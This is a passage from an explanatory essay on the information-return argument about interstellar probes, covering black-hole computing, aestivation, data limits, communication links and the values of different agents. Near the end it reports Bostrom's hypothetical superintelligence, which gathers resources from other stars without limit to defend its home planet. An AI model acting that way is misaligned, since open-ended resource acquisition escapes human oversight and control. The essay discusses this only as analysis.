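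A heavier black hole lasts longer, but it also takes longer to release its results, which could come out only in its radiation. By Lloyd's formula, a black hole of about three million tonnes would take 58 years to evaporate, which is also how long the colony would take to report. Physicists disagree on whether the radiation carries usable information, although Lloyd and Ng say most now think it does.

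Gravity may also reduce the maximum speed. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* puts the limit for a one-kilogram black hole at about 10⁴⁷ operations a second, thousands of times lower than Lloyd's. For a computer that stores its bits in atomic nuclei, it gives a limit of 10³⁹, only slightly lower than his 10⁴⁰.

By Lloyd's formulas, a black hole's computing speed is proportional to its mass and its lifetime to the cube of its mass, so a black hole with twice the mass could perform 16 times as many operations before it evaporated. A civilisation that learned to compute with black holes would therefore have a stronger reason to collect matter, though not necessarily to use it all in one place.

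### Moving to the cold edge of the galaxy

A civilisation could also look for somewhere colder. Ćirković and Bradbury (2006), in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, argue that civilisations which care most about computing will move outwards through the galaxy, because there is less starlight further out to warm solid bodies. They therefore suggest searching the outer galaxy for signs of advanced civilisations.

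Their own figures imply a small gain from escaping starlight. In the space between the nearest stars, starlight and the cosmic background radiation would together keep a large black object at about 3.5 kelvins. Without starlight, it would be at 2.7 kelvins, and each joule would erase less than 30 per cent more bits. Moving 10,000 light-years would achieve about half of that gain and take 100,000 years at a tenth of the speed of light. A computer would gain far more by moving from the Earth's neighbourhood to the space between the nearest stars, where each joule could erase about 80 times as many bits.

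Ćirković and Bradbury expect the migration to stop where matter becomes too thin, so matter is still valuable in their account. Their proposal also supports leaving home. Moving a civilisation's computers would take vastly more energy than sending a ten-tonne probe to build new ones at the destination.

### Waiting for a colder universe

A civilisation could wait for the universe to cool instead of going somewhere colder. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that the oldest civilisations are aestivating, as some animals do when they sleep through a hot season. The background radiation cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a minimum of 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins, and a joule will then be enough to erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as today. By their calculation, the Earth's mass, converted to energy, would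 then power more computing than the whole observable universe could today.

A civilisation would probably not achieve the full gain in computation from waiting for the universe to cool. At the lowest temperature, even one as large as a supercluster of galaxies would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit. A more realistic time to start is in about 270 billion years, when the temperature will be 10⁻⁸ kelvins. Below that temperature, quantum effects cause more errors than heat does, so further cooling helps less. The gain would still be a factor of about 270 million.

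Waiting multiplies the amount of computing each kilogram of matter can do by the same factor, so a civilisation that wants as much computing as possible still wants as much matter as possible. It also has to collect that matter early, because the expansion of the universe will carry most galaxies out of reach. Sandberg and colleagues therefore expect civilisations to expand first and sleep afterwards. They accept that a civilisation with limited goals might stay at home, since waiting would let it do a lot of computing with little matter, although it would risk losing its supply to others that expand.

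A sleeping civilisation has little reason to mind the return delay. If home plans to do most of its computing in 270 billion years, a probe's report will arrive in plenty of time, whether it takes 58 years or 550,000. Sandberg and colleagues mention that exploration could continue during the sleep, with the reports stored until the sleepers wake. The information-return argument's claim that home would finish first fails in this case, because home has deliberately put off the work.

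Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that there is no reason to wait. They argue that the scarce resource is negentropy, a measure of how far a system is from complete disorder, rather than energy. A computer can use one bit of negentropy to erase one bit of error at any temperature.

A civilisation with a hot object and a cold one can run an engine on the heat that flows between them and use the work to erase bits, sending the disorder into the colder object. This can continue until both objects are at the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how much disorder the two objects can still absorb, not on the temperature of the distant sky. Today's universe is full of objects at different temperatures, so a civilisation could compute for a very long time without losing anything by starting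 now.

Waiting helps only when everything that a civilisation controls has reached the same temperature *T*ᵣ, and it has to use the colder sky instead. If the sky is at temperature *T*, the number of bits it can then erase is

*N* = (*C*/(*k* ln 2)) × [*T*ᵣ/*T* − 1 − ln(*T*ᵣ/*T*)]

where *C* is the amount of heat needed to warm its matter by one kelvin. With matter at 300 kelvins, waiting for the sky to cool from 3 kelvins to 0.3 would let it erase about ten times as many bits.

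Even then, Bennett and colleagues think a civilisation could put off waiting by taking more matter. It could use a little insulating material to enclose some of the background radiation, use the contents as a new cold object, and repeat this for as long as it could find more matter. A cooling sky is therefore an extra reason to take control of as much of the universe as possible, including matter that is useless for other purposes.

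Sandberg confirmed that Bennett and colleagues had summarised the original argument fairly. His paper had already allowed that bits could be erased using a resource other than energy, but had assumed that a civilisation would usually have to do work to create that resource. Bennett and colleagues answer that a huge supply already exists in nature. A defender of waiting could still object that real containers leak, and that if the disorder escapes into a warm sky, the civilisation loses the benefit of a colder one. Bennett and colleagues leave open how good insulation can be and whether, in a more realistic model of the universe, waiting would still bring a benefit at the end.

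How urgently a civilisation should collect matter depends on whether it can convert mass into energy. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star loses about 0.07 per cent of its mass as light over its life. A civilisation that could convert the remaining mass would lose little by letting stars burn while it slept, but one that could use only starlight or fusion would be losing its main supply of energy every year at every star it had not reached.

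Hanson adds that a civilisation that wants to save energy by running slowly should start as early as it can, to give itself more time, and must stay alert to possible attacks. Some agents may not need so much computing. In the forum discussion *In physical eschatology is aestivation a sound strategy*, one participant argued that an artificial intelligence might need its results early to influence the fate of the universe. Another replied that a single star system may already provide enough computing to work out that fate and how best to control it.

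## What can be computed and what must be observed

Even the fastest computer that physics allows can work only with the information it has. This matters for the second step of the information-return argument, that home could compute whatever the probe would send back.

A colony at Alpha Centauri might send home the proof of a theorem or the design of a better engine. Both follow from mathematics and physical laws, which are the same at both stars, so people at home could work them out with enough computing. The colony might also report the chemistry of one planet's oceans, or how long life has existed there. Oceans with a different chemistry would obey the same laws, so people at home cannot deduce the right answer from the laws alone, and someone has to make measurements.

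In *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015), the planetary scientist Ian Crawford draws on the philosopher John Locke to argue that we cannot imagine genuinely new things and have to discover them. This seems too strong for mathematics, where people keep finding new results without new observations, but it is much more convincing for facts about a particular place.

### The data-processing inequality

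Information theory has an exact version of this limit. The mutual information *I*(*X*;*Y*) is the number of bits by which knowing *Y* reduces our uncertainty about *X*, on average. If a computer produces *Z* from *Y* alone, then

*I*(*X*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*)

Here *X* could be the surface of a planet, *Y* a telescope image of it and *Z* anything a computer makes from the image. However good the program is, its output contains no more information about the planet than the image does.

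Suppose astronomers divide a planet into 100 patches, each equally likely to be land or sea, so that a complete map would hold 100 bits. Their telescope cannot separate the patches and records only the total brightness, which shows how many are land. That number provides only about 4.4 bits about the map. If it is 50, about 10²⁹ different maps fit the measurement. The computer that Sandberg sketched around the Sun could list them all in far less than a second, but the list would not show which map is right. The astronomers could learn more by watching the brightness change as the planet rotates, but that would be a new measurement.

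The proof is short. We can write the information that *Y* and *Z* together give about *X* in two ways:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) + *I*(*X*;*Z*|*Y*) = *I*(*X*;*Z*) + *I*(*X*;*Y*|*Z*)

The bar means "once we know". Since *Z* comes from *Y* alone, it adds no information about *X* once we know *Y*, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so *I*(*X*;*Z*) cannot be larger than *I*(*X*;*Y*).

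Any other data the computer uses also count as part of *Y*. A program trained on photographs of the Earth might turn a blurred dot into a planet with sharp coastlines. The coastlines would look realistic, but their details would come from the Earth.

The same limit applies to real telescopes. Turyshev (2025), in *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-Like Exoplanets*, calculated that an ordinary telescope would need to be 162 kilometres wide to map an Earth-sized planet 33 light-years away in 10 by 10 pixels. With a smaller telescope, the whole planet's light falls in one blurred spot, and dividing that spot into smaller pixels does not recover the map.

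Processing can still make information usable when the data already contain it. A computer that breaks a code adds no information to the encrypted message, but it lets its owners read the message. Computing at home is therefore most useful when there is plenty of data that nobody has been able to interpret.

### Simulating a particular planet

To simulate a particular planet instead of obtaining an image of it, the home civilisation would still need that planet's initial conditions.

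Poor measurements can make even an easy calculation inaccurate. Eubanks, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System*, plan to send a swarm of tiny sails past Proxima b, a rocky planet that orbits Proxima Centauri every 11.2 days. The flight would take 21 years at a fifth of the speed of light, and astronomers see the planet as it was four years ago, so they must predict a position 25 years, or 831 orbits, later than the one they see at launch.

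The swarm's mission requires the planet's position to within about 0.2 per cent of its orbit. Eubanks and colleagues put the present error at 7.6 orbits, so the planet could be anywhere on its path. That figure matches the error implied by the uncertainty in the planet's distance from its star. The uncertainty they list for the orbital period is smaller and implies an error of about a fifth of an orbit, which is still about 100 times too large. Reducing the error would take better observations from home rather than a faster computer.

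In this example, the error grows in proportion to time. In a chaotic system, such as a planet's weather, small errors grow exponentially:

δ(*t*) = δ₀*e*^(λ*t*)

Here δ₀ is the error at the start and λ is the rate at which errors grow. If Δ is the largest error that a forecast can tolerate, the forecast is useful for a time

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Because of the logarithm, much more accurate measurements extend a forecast only a little. If errors double every two days, measurements a million times as accurate would add only 40 days. A forecast one year ahead would need starting measurements about 10⁵⁵ times as accurate as the forecast itself. Even predicting a storm's position to within 1,000 kilometres would require measuring starting positions to far less than the width of an atomic nucleus.

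The history of life may be at least as hard to reconstruct, since it depends on single mutations and on which asteroids hit the planet and when. The planet's rocks may preserve a record of these events, but a simulation at home would not contain that record unless somebody had read it.

An exact simulation would also need an enormous computer. Lloyd's computer of ordinary matter stores one bit in each atomic nucleus, but describing the position and motion of one atom takes many bits. To track every atom in a planet, such a computer would have to be much heavier than the planet.

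### Learning about planets in general

An agent that wants a general theory, rather than facts about a particular planet, could simulate millions of planets with different starting conditions and count how many develop oceans, continents or life. Chaos is less of a problem for this because averages can be predictable even when individual events are not. Forecasters do not know whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but they know that July will probably be warmer than January.

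This is the best case for simulation, which could replace many probes for such an agent. But the frequencies depend on the laws and starting conditions that the programmers put in. Crawford (2017), in *Direct Exoplanet Investigation using Interstellar Space Probes*, notes that astronomers have found whole classes of planets with no counterpart in the Solar System, including giant planets very close to their stars. He expects the variety of climates and geological processes to be greater still. Home would need to check its simulated planets against a sample of real ones, much of which it could observe without sending a probe.

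### Telescopes as a substitute for probes

A telescope can provide information about a distant planet much sooner than a probe because the light it collects has already made the journey. If the planet is 98 light-years away, the light arriving now left it 98 years ago. A probe launched now at a tenth of the speed of light would take nearly 1,100 years to reach the planet and send back data.

The most powerful telescope available to those who stay home may be the Sun. Its gravity bends light from a distant planet, focusing it along a line that starts about 548 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. In *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-like Exoplanets with the Solar Gravitational Lens*, Turyshev (2026) simulated a one-metre telescope on this line, at 650 times the Earth's distance, observing an Earth-sized planet 98 light-years away. The simulation used an Apollo 17 photograph of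 the Earth as the planet's surface.

The planet's light would appear in the telescope as a ring around the Sun. The full image would be 1.3 kilometres across, so the craft would have to move through it and measure the ring's brightness at 128 by 128 points. At 30 minutes per point, this would take about 11 months. A computer would then reconstruct the map from the measurements. In the simulation, it recovered details about 200 to 230 kilometres across, enough to show continents.

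The planet would supply about 80,000 photons a second, compared with six billion from the Sun's outer atmosphere. The simulation assumed that the telescope could separate the two. It did not test the journey, the radio link or the equipment for blocking sunlight. Clouds and the planet's rotation would also change the view during the 11 months, but the persistent surface features reappeared when Turyshev combined observations made at the same point in the rotation.

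Each telescope could observe only a small area of sky. *Ultra-High-Resolution Astronomy with the Solar Gravitational Lens* (2026) calls the lens a "constrained gravitational observatory" because astronomers have to choose the target before launch. To look at a planet one degree away, a telescope at that distance would have to move sideways by about 11 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun. But home could send one telescope for each planet. Eubanks and colleagues estimate that a laser able to launch a 3.6-gram sail at a fifth of light speed could launch 100 kilograms at 1.5 per cent of light speed. The 100-kilogram craft would reach the telescope's position in about eight months.

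A civilisation that can take Mercury apart could also easily build ordinary telescopes far beyond anything we can make. Turyshev's formula implies that seeing details one kilometre wide on an Earth-sized planet at Proxima Centauri would take a telescope about 27,000 kilometres across, roughly twice the Earth's diameter. Two linked telescopes 22,000 kilometres apart would have enough resolution, but they would also have to collect enough light.

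Telescopes therefore make the second step of the argument more plausible if we revise it to say that a civilisation could compute or observe from home what the probe would return. Pictures of a planet's surface would not justify sending the probe, since telescopes at home could provide them sooner.

Some facts leave little or no trace in a planet's light. Crawford lists several that we could probably learn only with instruments on the planet. Seismometers would reveal its internal structure, and measurements of radioactive decay in rock samples would date past events. A telescope might detect volcanic gases, but it would not show whether the volcanoes come from moving plates or from hot material rising under a single plate, or how long they have been active.

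Crawford quotes the astrobiologist Charles Cockell, who argues that the gases in a planet's atmosphere may not show whether anything is alive there, "regardless of the resolving power of the telescope". Geology can produce or absorb many of the same gases, and astronomers do not know enough about the planet's geology to subtract its contribution. A telescope could also miss life. Life existed on Earth long before oxygen built up in its atmosphere about 2.3 billion years ago, and distant astronomers might not have noticed it.

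Even if telescopes found life on another planet, they would reveal little about its cells, biochemistry or evolution. *A Comment on "The Far Future of Exoplanet Direct Characterization"* (2010) argues that detecting possible signs of life would make the limits of telescopes, and the benefits of going there, even more obvious. Better telescopes could therefore make some probes more valuable by showing where to send them.

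A craft that only flies past would miss most of this too, since it cannot land. Crawford thinks a thorough study would need a payload of about 100 tonnes, with several landers. A colonising probe would be well suited because it could arrive with three tonnes and build the laboratories there.

### Whether simulation could answer the Fermi question

In 2015, Cannell claimed that a young civilisation should be able to find the general answer to the Fermi paradox by detailed simulation alone, long before its probes reached distant stars. He imagined computers comparing vast numbers of possible histories of the galaxy with the observations we already have.

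The claim is strongest for the origin of life. Chemists know the laws that govern atoms, so in principle a computer could work out how often life begins on a planet like the early Earth. But direct simulation would be far too slow. The Earth's oceans contain about 1.4 × 10⁴⁷ atoms, and a molecular simulation has to advance in steps of about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. Even at one operation per atom per step, Sandberg's computer around the Sun would take more than 4,000 years to simulate one second. A civilisation that stayed home would need shortcuts and would have to check them against real chemistry, which it could do in its own laboratories.

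Simulation also has to connect with evidence. For two theories *A* and *B* and some evidence *E*, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(*A*|*E*)/*P*(*B*|*E*) = [*P*(*E*|*A*)/*P*(*E*|*B*)] × [*P*(*A*)/*P*(*B*)]

The last fraction is how likely one theory was relative to the other before the evidence. Simulations can help calculate the fraction in square brackets, which compares how well the theories predict the evidence. But if both predict the same observations, that fraction is 1 and the evidence does not favour either theory.

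Cannell's preferred answer was that the galaxy probably contains many civilisations hidden in the cold computers he described. A serious problem for this answer is that such a galaxy could look almost the same from here as an empty one. He conceded in the same essay that hiding would make it hard to tell how much of the galaxy these civilisations had settled.

Observations could still help us choose between some theories. Suppose life begins on one suitable planet in ten according to one theory, and on one in a billion according to another. Our own existence does little to show which is right, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet with life. If explorers chose another suitable planet at random and found life that had begun independently, the odds would shift towards the first theory by a factor of 100 million. If they examined 50 planets and found no life, the odds would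 shift towards the second by a factor of about 190.

Some of this evidence might be available at home. Independent life elsewhere in the Solar System would show that life can begin easily. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2025) offers another possibility, a search for signs of technology. It finds that in some imagined futures of the Earth, technology changes most of the surface. A gravitational-lens image of 128 by 128 to 256 by 256 pixels could provide evidence of such changes on another planet. Cannell suggested looking for unusually cold free-floating planets. But showing that hidden civilisations do not exist might require visiting the places where they could be hiding.

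### How much data a link can carry

A probe's discoveries are useful at home only if it can transmit them. The plan to send probes to Proxima b is a useful test because Eubanks and colleagues give most of the figures for the communication link. They would launch 1,000 sails and expect 270 in the main swarm to survive and report. Each sail has a laser that fires pulses lasting a billionth of a second, with an average power of 0.4 milliwatts. The sails time their pulses to reach Earth together.

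One combined pulse contains about 0.1 millijoules, or 2.3 × 10¹⁴ photons of blue light. The beam leaves a transmitter four metres wide and spreads to about 4.5 million kilometres across on the way. A one-square-kilometre receiver would catch about 15 photons if none were lost, but Eubanks and colleagues expect 3.2 after losses. They plan on 1,200 pulses a second and use a fifth of them for error correction. This gives about 900 bits a second, or 3.4 gigabytes a year, which would be enough for four or five uncompressed maps of Proxima b with one pixel per square kilometre.

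The true rate may be lower. With the background light they assume, the receiver would misread a proportion *p* of 10.8 per cent of the pulses. If it records only which of two time slots the pulse seemed to fall in, the most information that each pulse can reliably deliver is

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is about half a bit per pulse, so 1,200 pulses a second would deliver about 600 bits a second. A receiver that also used the number of photons in each slot could deliver more.

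A single small craft would send much less. *A Starshot Communication Downlink* (2020) gives an expected rate of 7 to 22 bits a second for a sail with a 100-watt laser transmitting to a 30-metre telescope at home, just after the craft passes Alpha Centauri, when the star's glare is worst. More power and larger optics would raise the rate but add weight. *Challenges in Scientific Data Communication from Low-Mass Interstellar Probes* (2018) describes the resulting choice between a light probe that arrives early and a heavy one that sends more data. With the laser launcher that Eubanks and colleagues describe, a 100-kilogram craft would take about 280 years to reach Proxima Centauri instead of 21.

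A colony avoids this choice because it can build its transmitter after arrival. *Interstellar communication. I. Maximized data rate for lightweight space-probes* (2017) estimates that a metre-sized transmitter at Alpha Centauri could send about 1,000 bits a second for each kilowatt. With the megawatt that Crawford thinks a full scientific study would need, the rate becomes a million bits a second. Making the transmitter 100 metres wide as well would make the beam 10,000 times as concentrated, and the rate could reach ten billion bits a second, enough to send the swarm's whole year of data in about three seconds.

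The receiver can be enlarged too. According to *Engineering an Interstellar Communications Network by Deploying Relay Probes* (2022), the data rate rises with the fourth power of the diameter when both ends of a link use larger optics. Doubling both diameters gives 16 times the rate, as long as the detectors can keep up. A low data rate is therefore a weak objection to a colony whose industry can build larger optics, though it is a good objection to a gram-sized probe.

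### What another report is worth

Those at home wait 58 years for the colony's first report from Alpha Centauri, but the news is only 4.4 years old when it arrives. A telescope image of the same planet is just as old, because its light has travelled the same distance.

If half the facts about a civilisation change every century, 97 per cent of a report from Alpha Centauri will still be true when it arrives, but only half of a report from 100 light-years away will be. The home civilisation may also have learned some of the same facts in the meantime. Over 58 years, its telescopes might produce better pictures of a planet than the probe was designed to send, but they would be much less likely to replace the probe's rock samples.

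If the people at home have powerful computers, observations should be far scarcer than the computing power to study them. Anderson expected the opposite problem, with reports overwhelming the people at home. Sandberg's computer could do about 10⁴⁸ operations for every bit that arrived from the Proxima swarm. Even at the colony's ten billion bits a second, it could do 10⁴¹ operations per bit.

If biological minds had to read the reports, their attention could still be scarce, and the colony could help by sending only its most surprising results. But by the data-processing inequality, a summary cannot contain more information about the planet than the original data, and it will usually contain less. The home civilisation would therefore want the colony to keep the originals in case a new question came up.

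Each further planet may also teach home less. Suppose home wants to know what fraction *f* of planets have life. If it examines *n* planets, the typical error in its estimate is

√[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*]

If the true fraction is 10 per cent, a sample of 100 planets gives an error of about 3 percentage points. Reducing this to 0.3 points takes 10,000 planets. With one suitable planet per star and stars as common as Hart found them, the probes would have to travel up to about 93 light-years instead of 20. At a tenth of light speed, the last reports would arrive after about 1,000 years instead of 220.

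Those at home could use Harwit's reasoning about repeat finds to judge when to stop exploring. They can estimate the chance that the next planet will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of planets examined. If explorers have visited 100 planets and seen 20 kinds only once, the chance is about 20 per cent.

Crawford expects a constant stream of discoveries from a frontier he considers potentially infinite, and Anderson expected the same from a single living planet. Both could be right about the number of new facts even if general lessons become rarer. A biologist might spend a lifetime studying a thousandth living planet without changing the theory of how life begins.

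The first planet found with life of independent origin would teach biologists more than later ones. All known life shares a common ancestry, so biologists cannot easily tell which of its features any life would need and which are accidents of its history on Earth. If an independent example lacked some of these shared features, it would show that they are not necessary. Later planets would teach less, which is a reason to stop sending probes at some point, but this does not reduce the value of the first visit.

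## Goals that need nothing sent back

An agent that has learned all it wants to know about other stars may still want to settle them. The information-return argument leaves this out because it starts from the premise that a probe is worth only the information it sends home.

### Four agents and the same probe

Suppose four agents can each send the ten-tonne probe to Alpha Centauri or keep the probe's resources at home. The first wants knowledge at home, and the second wants more matter and energy at home. The third wants as many good lives as possible, wherever people live them. The fourth needs only modest resources, which it already has.

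The table shows what each agent gains by sending the probe. For the first three, the unit is the value of what the probe's resources would have produced at home.

| What the agent wants | Gain from sending the probe | Delay that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge at home | *Ke*^(−*rD*) − 1 | Travel, building and signal: 58 years |
| Matter and energy at home | *fRe*^(−*rS*) − 1 | Travel, building and delivery: 58 years for energy, centuries for matter |
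| Good lives anywhere | *Re*^(−*rA*) − 1 | Travel and building: 54 years |
| A modest amount, *M* | min(*H* + *R*, *M*) − min(*H*, *M*) | None if home already has enough |

*r* is the discount rate, and *K* is the value of the information in the report that home has not already found out when the report arrives. *f* is the share of the colony's resources that reaches home, *S* is the time until they arrive, and *A* is the time until the colony starts work. *H* is what home already has, so the fourth agent gains nothing if *H* is at least *M*.

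Leaving out the signal time makes little difference for a probe to Alpha Centauri. With an *R* of 10¹⁵, the third agent should send the probe if its discount rate is below 0.64 a year, compared with 0.6 for an agent that has to wait for results. The difference is larger for a probe that travels at nearly the speed of light, because the signal then takes about as long as the journey.

The case for a colony depends more on whether computing at home can replace what the colony produces. If computers at home prove a theorem before the colony's proof arrives, the second proof is worth almost nothing. But a happy life at Alpha Centauri keeps its value even if people at home are happy too. Computers at home could also run minds that live good lives, but each mind needs matter and energy, so a second star would still allow about twice as many.

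Sandberg and colleagues divide goals in a similar way. A civilisation that values knowledge shared among all its members needs contact between them, but one that values the happiness or beauty of each place for its own sake has a reason to keep expanding even after contact becomes impossible.

The fourth agent has the best reason to stay at home, but even an agent with purely local goals may want distant resources. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2022) quotes an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could still use resources from other stars to calculate better ways of arranging the planet and to build stronger defences around it. Bostrom expects each further resource to become easier to acquire, so the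 superintelligence might keep gathering them indefinitely, even if each one helped less than the last.

Whether the fourth agent would do the same depends on how certain it wants to be. If a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping what it needs is enough, it can stop once it reaches that figure. If it wants the highest possible chance, another star will always be of some use, and the delay matters again because help from that star has to reach home.

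### Matter, energy and people

The second agent wants something that computing cannot provide. A better program can get more work out of the matter the agent already has, but it cannot increase the amount of matter.

Energy is easier to send home than matter because light can carry it. If a colony at Alpha Centauri built a laser transmitter 1,000 kilometres wide, its beam would be only about 100 kilometres wide when it reached the Solar System. The first energy could arrive as soon as the first report. The home system would need larger radiators to make full use of it.

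Matter has to travel more slowly, or most of it goes on fuel. Shulman, whose 2018 comparison of interest rates also covered physical goods, suggested that patient people at home could receive a much larger share of the colony's resources if ships took slow orbits, at a thousandth of the speed of light or less. With the exhaust speed that Armstrong and Sandberg derive for fusion, the choice for a cargo from Alpha Centauri looks like this:

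| Speed of the cargo | Time to reach home | Fuel for each tonne delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001*c* | 4,400 years | 24 kilograms |
| 0.01*c* | 440 years | 270 kilograms |
| 0.1*c* | 44 years | 9.8 tonnes |

If the colony sends back a cargo with the mass of the Earth, it returns about 6 × 10²⁰ times the mass of the ten-tonne probe. Counting only mass, an agent with a discount rate below about 10 per cent a year would find the launch worthwhile at a hundredth of light speed. At a thousandth of light speed, the limit is about 1 per cent. But the cargo would add only about a fifth of a per cent to the mass of the planets at home, a small improvement for the civilisation as a whole.

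Sandberg and colleagues calculate how much matter a far more ambitious civilisation could bring home from other galaxies. The expansion of the universe carries those galaxies away, so each shipment has to travel towards home faster than the space in between grows. They assume a perfect rocket whose exhaust moves at the speed of light, and ignore braking at the end. If colonies were already in place everywhere, a supercluster (a large group of galaxies) could collect about 12,400 times its own mass. Because the colonists first have to travel outwards while the expansion continues, the figure falls to about 2,700.

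That would be 7.7 per cent of all the mass within reach, with the rest lost or used as fuel. The yield would be about a hundred times lower if the rockets could not run on thin gas and dark matter. Such a project would also turn a large part of whole galaxies into radiation, which we should be able to see. We have seen no sign of this, which Sandberg and colleagues take as evidence that nobody nearby is gathering matter on this scale.

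Over billions of years, the Sun will brighten and then fade. Shulman suggested that minds could move slowly to other stars instead of bringing new resources to this one. Computing at home cannot replace this move, because the computers also need a working source of energy. A probe sent long before the move would have time to prepare the new system.

The move might need very little mass. Olson notes that estimates of the information in a human brain are often in the hundreds of terabytes, while a gram of DNA can already store hundreds of petabytes, enough for about a thousand brains. If a brain held 300 terabytes, a link that carried ten billion bits a second could transmit it in less than three days. The amount of data is therefore not the obstacle, but nobody knows how to record a brain as data or restart it.

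### What distant stars are worth to an impartial agent

An impartial agent counts a good life equally wherever and whenever somebody lives it. In 2003, Bostrom calculated what such an agent loses while other stars go unused, and called this loss "astronomical waste". He put the number of stars in our local supercluster at about 10¹³. If each supported ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. With lifetimes of a century, each second of delay in settling those stars would prevent more than ten trillion possible lives.

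That was his conservative estimate. He also considered using each star's energy to run human minds on computers. He assumed 10⁴² operations a second for each star and 10¹⁷ for each mind, so the supercluster could support 10³⁸ minds at a time.

His conservative figure for a single star is 10¹⁸ century-long lives over ten billion years. The probe to Alpha Centauri takes 54 years to arrive and build a colony, so about five billion of those lives, or five in every billion, are never lived. The delay is therefore almost irrelevant to an impartial agent that does not discount the future, although it seems decisive to an agent waiting for an answer.

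Such an agent might discount the price of steel or computing time but not happiness. Sandberg and colleagues cite the philosopher John Broome's distinction between commodities and fundamental goods. It makes sense to value a commodity less if it arrives late, because an investor could use an earlier one to produce more. It is harder to see why a person's happiness should count for less because she lives in a later century.

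Bostrom argued that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, because the stars will last for billions. An impartial agent might therefore spend its first ten tonnes on safety at home and launch later. It would lose nearly everything it cares about only if it never launched.

His argument does not apply to every agent that wants good lives. An agent that cares only about people who already exist loses nothing when possible people are never born, and it needs other stars only as far as existing people can use them. The same arithmetic can also hold for an agent that doesn't care about people at all. If it wanted as many sundials as possible, and sundials lasted forever, it would hardly matter when the colony made them.

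A colony that spends resources on happiness might lose to one that spends everything on expansion. *Burning the cosmic commons* (Hanson, 1998) argues that selection may eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave, because those who launch the most successful seeds will be the ancestors of most later colonists, whatever their founders wanted.

Shulman replied in 2012 by comparing two civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand. He pointed out that the Eudaimonians can expand as fast as the Locusts and begin producing happy lives once there is nothing left to compete for.

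The Eudaimonians' probes would need a few extra instructions. Shulman thought a probe might already carry many exabytes of navigational and technical data, and that instructions about what to do after colonisation might add a billionth to that. Since data storage is only a small part of the craft, he guessed that the instructions would slow it by a trillionth. After the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind.

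His guess may be too high. A billionth of an exabyte is a gigabyte, which at the density of DNA storage weighs a few billionths of a gram. That is less than a quadrillionth of the mass of a ten-tonne probe. Writing instructions that reliably produce good lives could be very difficult, but the extra work would be done before launch and would not make the probe heavier.

Even a tiny disadvantage would matter if the race went on for ever. Shulman answered that only a limited number of galaxies are within reach, so selection has limited time to work. One reader agreed that the strategy could succeed but thought that competing as aggressively as the Locusts and then stopping would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that patience is easier to program into a probe than to find in a human.

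### Colonies that can never report

The expansion of the universe limits communication as well as travel. Because the expansion is accelerating, a light signal sent today will never reach galaxies that are now more than about 16.6 billion light-years away, a boundary called the cosmic event horizon. According to *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013), galaxies beyond it have already emitted the last light that will ever reach us.

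Olson treats the 16.6 billion light-years as a budget. Anything that takes time uses up the distance that light could have travelled meanwhile, with all distances scaled to their present size. If a probe travels to a galaxy at distance *x* at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, the journey uses *x*/*v* of the budget. Each signal between the new colony and home then uses another *x*. If *n* signals in turn exhaust the budget, then

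*x*/*v* + *nx* = *L*

where *L* is 16.6 billion light-years. Solving for *x* gives

*x* = *vL*/(1 + *vn*)

This is the greatest distance a probe can ever reach when *n* = 0, and the greatest distance from which a new colony can still send one signal home when *n* = 1. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share of the final civilisation that can signal home is 1/(1 + *v*)³. These formulas give the following figures.

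| Speed of expansion | Farthest colony | Farthest colony that can signal home | Share of final volume that never can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1*c* | 1.7 billion light-years | 1.5 billion light-years | 25% |
| 0.26*c* | 4.3 billion light-years | 3.4 billion light-years | 50% |
| 0.5*c* | 8.3 billion light-years | 5.5 billion light-years | 70% |
| Almost *c* | 16.6 billion light-years | 8.3 billion light-years | 87.5% |

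A faster civilisation receives signals from a larger region, but it also settles far more galaxies that can never send one back. The speed in the table is the average speed of the frontier, including stops to build new probes. Olson assumes that this speed stays constant, no other civilisation gets in the way and the universe keeps expanding as cosmologists now expect.

The limit on exchanging messages does not affect the probe to Alpha Centauri. Gravity holds the Milky Way and its neighbours together, so colonies within this group could exchange messages with home for as long as they survived. The limit applies to galaxies outside the group. A colony in NGC 300, about six million light-years away, could exchange about 2,770 messages with the Milky Way, and one in the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away, could exchange around 70.

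Beyond the greatest signalling distance, the return delay is infinite, so a colony there is worth nothing to an agent that wants knowledge at home, however patient it is. Olson makes the same point about Bostrom's superintelligence with purely local goals. Colonies beyond the limit would use resources and bring it no benefit, so it would presumably stop at the limit and leave up to seven-eighths of the galaxies within reach unsettled. An impartial agent would count every life in those galaxies in full.

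Olson compares founding colonies we can never observe to having distant descendants. Parents may want children partly for support in old age. Nobody expects help from great-great-grandchildren, but many people still want to leave them a better world. He thinks such colonies may turn out to be "the most important part of humanity's cosmic legacy". The comparison is good evidence that humans can value something they will never see, but we can't infer from it how many other agents would.

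He also describes an expansion that can continue without anyone at home wanting it. If the settlers of each galaxy have their own reasons to settle the next, expansion will continue even if their goals change completely along the way. Continued expansion alone would offer little comfort to an impartial agent that launched the first probe to produce good lives.

### Colonies that change their goals

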